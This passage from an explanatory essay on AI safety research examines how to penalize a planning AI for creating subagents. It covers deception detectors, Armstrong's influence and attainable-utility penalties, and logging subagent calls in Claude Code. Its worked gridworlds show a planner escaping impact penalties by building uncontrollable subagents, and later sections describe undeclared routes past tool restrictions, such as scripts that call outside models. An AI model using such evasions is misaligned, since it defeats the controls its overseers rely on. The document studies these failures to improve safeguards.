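- Another feature may stand out more than the truth. When the researchers asked whether public statements were factually correct, most methods picked up their political leaning instead. A reporter might similarly respond to whether a plan sounds autonomous.
- Nearly all the examples may be of one kind. In one experiment, 99% or 100% of the computer commands in the training set were safe. Most plans probably create no agents.
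- A question may have no definite answer. The researchers mixed mathematics with political value judgments to see whether the methods would be less confident about the politics. Borderline cases of agency might need the same caution.

Combining several methods helped only partly. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) shows a related limit with a test that asked a model which of two poems was better, when the hidden rule was to prefer the one that mentioned the sun. The paper's method did no better than guessing, because the model's idea of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. If the designers define "agent" for their own purposes, for example as anything they couldn't correct without considering its goals, they can't assume the planner already has that concept.

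*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model to answer to evaluators of varying quality and then asking it to answer as if its evaluator were ideal. This works only if the model has learned what a better evaluator would notice. The designers would still have to find out whether it had learned this for plans that no actual evaluator understood.

### Testing whether the planner is honest

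A deception detector could in principle provide an independent check on the planner's reports. Such a detector is meant to catch strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve a goal. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers can't yet test one properly because they don't have enough examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

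Much misleading behavior has a simpler explanation than an intent to deceive. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may be trying to fool its owner, or may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. One test is whether the dog gives up when the owner is clearly skeptical. Similarly, a planner might leave the controller's copies out of its report because an overseer would object, or because it learned during training that short reports score well.

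Role-play also makes it harder to tell whether a model is lying. In one honesty test, the prompt tells a model that it is a secret service agent hiding a security incident from the president. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that all the documents were secure and described its own posture and expression. The test counts this as dishonest, but the model may have been writing fiction. Prompts can also change what a model appears to believe. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, and found it very difficult to make Gemini drop the claim, so it may not have been lying when it gave the wrong name.

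Smith and colleagues trace these problems to the way people attribute beliefs and goals. Like Dennett, they treat a system as having a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps predict its behavior. Someone who knows two of the three things, a system's beliefs, its goals and its actions, can often infer the third. Observers can usually assume that an animal wants food or safety, so its actions reveal what it believes. With a language model, both the beliefs and the goals are uncertain. Its apparent beliefs also change with the prompt, and in a conversation its statements are its only actions.

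Checking whether the planner is honest takes the same kind of judgment as deciding whether something is an agent. An observer has to attribute beliefs and goals to the planner, and several sets of beliefs and goals may fit its behavior equally well.

A planner that acts in the world provides more evidence than a chatbot. If it reports that the controller will stay on one computer but sets aside money for outside servers, its actions contradict its report. Smith and colleagues see promise in studying systems that act, though they warn that realistic settings also allow more explanations for what a system does. Written reasoning can also help when a model states that it intends to deceive. But a detector that researchers have tested only on such cases may miss a planner that never writes down its intention.

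## Charging for influence or for declared acts of creation instead

Even with an honest and accurate forecast, someone has to decide whether anything in it is an agent. Designers might avoid this by penalizing the planner for something easier to determine. In *Tackling the subagent problem*, Armstrong mentions several ways to control subagents besides recognizing and forbidding them: restricting the planner's outputs so that it can't create any, limiting their influence, or keeping them aligned with the original agent.

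### Finding agents by their influence

Armstrong's *Detecting agents and subagents* (2015) gives up on recognizing agents in general, because agents need not have separate sensors, actuators and goals, and a planner could hide one in the activity of the internet. A superintelligent AI that is transforming the world is much easier to notice.

Armstrong's definition picks out the part of the world at a given moment that would be most valuable to know about, or to change, for somebody concerned with the future. Just after a superintelligent AI starts running, that part is probably the AI. To make "valuable" more precise, Armstrong imagines a passive system that wants resources and sees everything, but can pass only limited information to an active copy of itself. It would almost certainly mention the AI, because the AI would be competing for the same resources.

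A new subagent would show up as a shift in importance. Suppose that changing the delivery planner's goal on Monday would alter the future a great deal, but by Tuesday changing it would alter very little, and a program on a rented server has become crucial instead. The planner has probably created a subagent that it no longer controls, since changing the planner's goal would still matter if it did.

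A commenter objected that this definition picks out powerful things, not agents. That is partly an advantage for a penalty, which would then also cover a plan to release a virus. The definition misses agents that have little effect on the future. Armstrong thought a good satisficer should never show up as a powerful agent, which would suit Yudkowsky, who wanted to let mild optimizers build other mild ones.

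Armstrong also considered that an AI might cheat by making its behavior depend on the position of every atom in the solar system, so that every atom seemed important. An observer could detect this by imagining the same atoms without the AI, since they would no longer matter. He concluded that the definition was underspecified rather than easy to hack, but the missing details include how to measure importance and who measures it.

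### Comparing the planner with an imaginary maximizer

Armstrong tried to fill in those details in *Agents detecting agents* (2015). He argued that even without a definition of an agent, people able to build dangerous AI could produce examples of agents to use as a scale. One example is a maximizer that expands to fill all the space it can reach. It would eventually find any other agent hidden there, or run into trouble because of it, unless that agent hid so well that it had no visible effect. The observer only has to predict what would happen if the maximizer existed, so nobody has to build it.

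The importance of an event W to an agent with goal v is the difference W makes to how well the goal turns out:

importance of W = |E[v, given W] − E[v, given not W]|

Let v be the amount of computing power the imaginary maximizer collects. It would collect 1,000 units if the delivery planner never started and 998 if the planner started and drew up a schedule, so starting the planner has an importance of 2. If the planner commissioned an unrestrained optimizer that competed for computers, the maximizer might collect only 500 units, raising the importance to 500. Armstrong wanted the planner to be much less important than the maximizer, and about equally unimportant whether or not the maximizer exists.

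The calculation doesn't require deciding whether the optimizer is an agent. Dennett's Martian, who sees only mechanisms, would still predict that the maximizer ends up with half the computers. Better prediction therefore wouldn't remove the penalty, whereas it can under the Bayesian test.

But the observer's model still matters, because somebody has to define which goals count. One goal might be "make staples if the planner starts, and paperclips if it doesn't", which would make even a harmless planner seem vitally important. Armstrong wanted a broad class of goals that aren't about the planner itself, and measured importance by the largest effect on any of them. He doubted that a universal measure of importance exists, and he admitted that "much less important" is ill-defined. One of his suggestions was to use a human life as the scale, so that starting the planner would matter to the future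 about as much as one person's death.

The estimates would come from an idealized predictor with immense computing power. That predictor doesn't exist, so the planner would have to estimate its output. This is like having the planner report another observer's judgment, except that here the planner is the weaker of the two and may get the answer wrong.

The agency test also returns in a more ambitious version of the proposal. Armstrong worried that a planner might treat one specific maximizer differently, for example by trying to destroy it, so he wanted to compare the planner with maximizers in general. He suggested identifying maximizers by asking whether "this object is a v maximiser" is a good model of the object. This test is close to Dennett's intentional stance, but it would decide only which objects belong on the measuring scale, not whether the planner's creations are agents.

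### Penalizing gains and losses of power

Other proposals measure the planner's influence directly. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, looked for a general concept of low impact that would keep a powerful AI from changing the world extensively even if its goal was dangerous. A later approach, attainable utility, measures an agent's power by how well it could achieve various goals. If an agent can achieve many more goals today than it could yesterday, it has probably become more powerful.

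Designers choose a set of test goals and a baseline to compare the actual world with. In simplified form, the penalty is:

D = average over the test goals of |V_R(actual state) − V_R(baseline state)|

V_R is the score the planner would expect on test goal R if it abandoned its task and pursued R as well as possible. The planner maximizes its task reward minus ω times D, where ω sets the size of the penalty.

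Two baselines are common. In the inaction baseline, like the one in the agent-creation penalty, the planner does nothing from the start. In the stepwise inaction baseline, it does nothing on its last turn only. Neither requires a list of agents, so a penalty on power seems to avoid the problem of recognizing agents.

### How a subagent gets past the penalty

Armstrong showed in 2020 that a planner can escape such penalties by building a subagent. In one of his gridworlds, the planner is a robot that earns a reward when any robot reaches a blue button, and the reward is worth less the longer this takes. The only test goal is to get any robot onto a red button. The planner starts eight moves from the red button and should not get closer, because that would count as gaining power.

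A short corridor leads to the blue button in nine moves but runs right past the red one. A long corridor takes 28 moves and stays at least eight moves from the red button. A one-way door stands just before the blue button. A robot that has gone through it can't turn back toward the red button, so standing near the blue button doesn't count as a gain in power.

Suppose each turn of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. At the start, V_R is 0.9^8, or 0.43. If the planner walked down the short corridor, V_R would reach 0.90 on the square next to the red button. With an ω of 1, the penalty for that square alone would be 0.47, more than the 0.39 the planner would earn by pressing the blue button after nine moves. The planner therefore takes the long corridor and earns 0.05.

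It could do better by building a subagent from three parts lying nearby. This is how the plan works under the inaction baseline, if the penalty applies only to gains in power:

1. The planner assembles the subagent without its legs. The planner is still eight moves from the red button, so D stays at zero.
2. It programs the subagent to take the short corridor, never to step on the red button, and to ignore any later orders. It makes this program hard to change.
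3. It attaches the legs and switches the subagent on.
4. The subagent walks past the red button. It is now one move away, but the planner is still eight moves away and can't order the subagent onto the button. V_R is still 0.43, and D is still zero.
5. The subagent reaches the blue button, and the planner gets the reward.

If building takes five turns, the reward comes after 14 turns and is worth 0.23, more than four times what the planner could earn by walking. The plan is worthwhile whenever building takes fewer than 19 turns. Without the one-way door, the planner would also be penalized near the end of the long corridor, so sending a subagent could be its only way to avoid a penalty.

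The planner must give up control for this to work. If it could tell the subagent to go south and the subagent would obey, V_R would rise to 0.90 as the subagent passed the red button. The subagent also can't press the red button on its way, because the planner could then expect to achieve the test goal just by waiting. The penalty was meant to prevent the planner from becoming able to reach the red button quickly, but it now only prevents the subagent from pressing it.

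Armstrong's *Appendix* (2020) makes the gain in power more obvious. In its gridworld, any robot that enters one of several alcoves can teleport anywhere from then on. Teleporting is the only way to reach the red button, so the penalty discourages the planner from approaching an alcove. The planner builds a subagent without approaching an alcove, then does nothing. The subagent enters an alcove and teleports to the blue button. It can now go anywhere, but the measured penalty under the stepwise baseline is zero.

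### Which baselines fail

The stepwise baseline fails more completely because it compares the actual world with one in which the planner did nothing on its last turn. Once the subagent is running, the planner actually does nothing, so the two worlds are identical and D is zero whatever the subagent does. Only building the subagent could incur a penalty, and the planner avoids this by programming the subagent to wait for two turns, so that it can't yet affect how quickly the planner could reach the red button. After that, the subagent can even press the red button without penalty.

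Designers can also compare how the two worlds would develop over several more turns, which catches delayed effects such as a vase on a conveyor belt that will later smash it. These forecasts assume that the planner follows a fixed policy. If that policy is to do nothing, the comparison starts to work like the inaction baseline, because the planner's actual behavior matches the forecast. If it is any other policy, the planner can program the subagent to behave well only while the planner follows that policy, then deviate from it so that the subagent no longer has to behave well.

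Penalties on losing power are harder to escape. In another version, the planner has to give its own legs to the subagent. The planner could then no longer reach the red button, and it would be penalized for losing power. To avoid that penalty under the inaction baseline, it has to build a subagent that would still fetch the red button's reward if ordered to.

| Baseline | Penalty on gaining power | Penalty on losing power |
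|---|---|---|
| Planner did nothing on its last turn | A subagent can cancel it | A subagent can cancel it |
| Planner did nothing from the start | A subagent can mostly cancel it | Still works |

Attainable utility normally penalizes both gains and losses, so a subagent has to keep V_R close to its original value. Armstrong's most extreme solution is a subagent that locks the planner in a box and promises to obey it under conditions that will never occur. The promise keeps the planner's theoretical power near its original level while the subagent does as it likes.

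These are worked examples, not experiments with trained systems. A planner with many test goals would have to satisfy many more constraints at once, but it would also have many more ways to satisfy them, and its subagent would only need to lower the penalty, not remove it. One commenter on *Appendix* called the gap between measured and actual power the main open problem in measuring impact.

### Why counting the subagent's power is difficult

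The penalty could include the subagent's power, so that the planner is penalized when the subagent comes within one move of the red button. The observer would still have to judge what counts as an agent, because it would need to recognize the subagent and then decide what the subagent *could* do. The subagent in the gridworld follows a fixed program, so it is no more able to turn south than a boulder rolling down the corridor. Asking what would happen if the boulder decided to turn south makes little sense, and it is unclear why the question makes more sense for the subagent.

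The designers could avoid that verdict by counting what anyone could achieve, including people. But the planner would then have a reason to keep people from becoming more capable. To count only the planner and its subagents, the designers would have to draw a boundary around them, and where to draw the boundary is the first choice in Abel and colleagues' frame.

Even a perfect agency test wouldn't fully close the gap. If the planner could stop itself from turning while it walked, it could take the short corridor without being able to step onto the red button. It would avoid the penalty by restricting its own future options, without creating anything.

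The other parts of the penalty also depend on somebody's choices:

- The test goals determine what counts as power. The red button in the teleporter world works only because a robot has to teleport to reach it. A test goal that a robot could achieve on foot might not register the new ability at all.
- The baseline determines which changes are free. A commenter on Armstrong's *New(ish) AI control ideas* (2015) asked what would happen if leaving an AI switched off would have led somebody to create a dangerous optimizer instead. The do-nothing world would then contain the very thing the designers feared.
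- The model has to predict what the planner would achieve if it pursued goals it will never pursue. Two observers can agree about everything that will actually happen and still disagree about this.

This is still progress, because observers who disagree about these hypothetical cases can sometimes run a simulation to see who is right, whereas a simulation would not settle a disagreement about whether something counts as an agent. Designers can also write down the test goals and baseline in advance. The drawback is that the penalty applies to useful influence too.

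### Charging for acts that leave a record

A simpler option is to charge for specific acts, such as starting a training run, copying a model's weights or calling a subagent that the software labels as one. If c_k is the charge for one act of type k and n_k is the number of such acts in a plan, the score is:

S(plan) = U(plan) − sum over all types k of c_k × n_k

Two people with the same log should usually calculate the same total penalty, even if they disagree about what counts as an agent. The designers still choose which acts are penalized and by how much, but they can do so before the planner starts.

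Some coding tools already keep suitable records. In Claude Code, a tool from the company Anthropic in which the AI model Claude writes and runs software, the model can delegate work to subagents with their own instructions. According to Anthropic's documentation from late November 2026, each delegation appears in the transcript as a tool call with the subagent's name and a short description of the task. The software also stores a separate transcript for each subagent under an ID. Users can have a script run automatically whenever a subagent starts, and that script could add the charge.

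By default, subagents can create their own subagents up to three layers below the main conversation, and the tool for creating them stops working while 20 are running. There is no limit on the total created over a session, so penalizing each call to that tool would add a restraint on that total.

Even here, there may be fewer IDs than runs, because Claude can resume a finished subagent, which starts a new run under the old ID. The software also deletes transcripts after 30 days by default, so a long-running planner would need a separate record.

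### What the record leaves out

Suppose the charge is 30 points for a training run and 2 points for each call to a declared subagent. If the delivery planner trains the unrestrained optimizer itself, the plan's score falls from 95 to 65, and drawing up the schedule scores higher, at 80. But if the planner buys a finished optimizer from a supplier, the log contains only a purchase, and the plan keeps its 95 points.

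A planner can also create agents through actions that the log records as ordinary ones. It can write a search program by hand, which the log records as a file edit. It can also hire an employee or spread an idea, two of the hard cases in *The subagent problem is really hard*. Designers could add each of these to the list of declared acts, but the planner can look for others that are still missing.

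Restricting a coding agent's tools leaves a large gap if the agent can still use the command line. Anthropic notes that a subagent without file-editing tools can still change files through the command line. Similarly, a planner without the tool for creating subagents might write a script that calls a language model over the internet, unless a permission rule or another barrier stops it. A subagent can also leave a command running after its turn ends.

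A charge can therefore make matters worse. Suppose the planner can divide the delivery area among three declared subagents and get a plan that scores 88 points, or write a script that does the same thing through an outside service and get one that scores 86. Without a charge, it uses the declared subagents, whose work people can read. A charge of 2 points for each of the three calls lowers that plan's score to 82, so the planner switches to the script. It would keep using the declared subagents only if the charge were below two thirds of a point per call. It seems better to keep the charge for declared delegation low and block the undeclared routes where possible, for example by cutting off internet access.

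The count also treats harmless and dangerous subagents alike. A subagent that searches a folder for a file adds as much to the penalty as one that plans a company's delivery network. Another commenter on *New(ish) AI control ideas* suggested penalizing resources instead, with a penalty that grows quickly with the AI's hardware, electricity costs, intelligence and code complexity. Someone replied that this penalty would have to cover everything the AI caused to exist, including copies and subagents.

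Hardware and electricity use is easy to measure on the designers' own machines and doesn't require an agency test. On other people's machines, the observer has to predict how much of the use is due to the plan. The same reply raised the problem that, under any heavy penalty on power, an AI might know how to cure cancer and keep it secret because telling anyone would have too large an effect. Its creators would then be tempted to weaken the penalty.

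### Letting new agents inherit the constraints

Designers could allow new agents that have the same constraints as the planner, rather than discouraging the creation of agents. Claude Code does this to some extent, since a rule that blocks a command in the main conversation also blocks it for subagents.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has argued that some constraints would pass to copies automatically. He proposes training agents to be neutral about when people shut them down, so that they would not give up anything to make an early shutdown less likely. An AI system can copy itself by copying its parameters, the numbers set by training, and the copy would also be neutral. Making an equally capable copy that was not neutral would be much harder, because the agent would probably have to train it and then find a way to get the new system to do what it wants. Thornley adds that people could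 watch for this one kind of behavior more easily than for every possible way of resisting shutdown.

He also expects that neutral agents won't give up anything to hide the subagents they create, so people would probably notice them. But he concedes that it is hard to ensure that agents always prefer to create subagents that people can shut down. His argument suggests that exact copies are fairly safe, but it is less informative about a planner that buys a finished optimizer. Buying one takes no training and may be the cheapest option open to the planner.

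Copying a system's parameters preserves only the constraints that those parameters contain. For example, a quantilizer may consist of a network that scores plans and a separate program that picks at random from the best ones. Someone who copies the network and attaches a program that always picks the top plan has built a maximizer without any training.

The wording of a constraint also affects whether copies inherit it. In the teleporter world, Armstrong gives the subagent the same goal as the planner, including the penalty. But the penalty refers to the *planner's* power, so the subagent can gain any amount of power as long as the planner's measured power stays the same. For a copy to inherit the limit, the penalty has to refer to whichever system is using it. Thornley's neutrality carries over to copies because each copy is neutral about its own shutdown.

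Even if the copies are perfect, the total risk grows with the number of copies, much as it grows over time when one quantilizer chooses a plan every day. The designers would need to limit the number of copies or penalize the system for each one. They can count the copies without deciding whether a copy is an agent, as long as the copies stay on computers they monitor.
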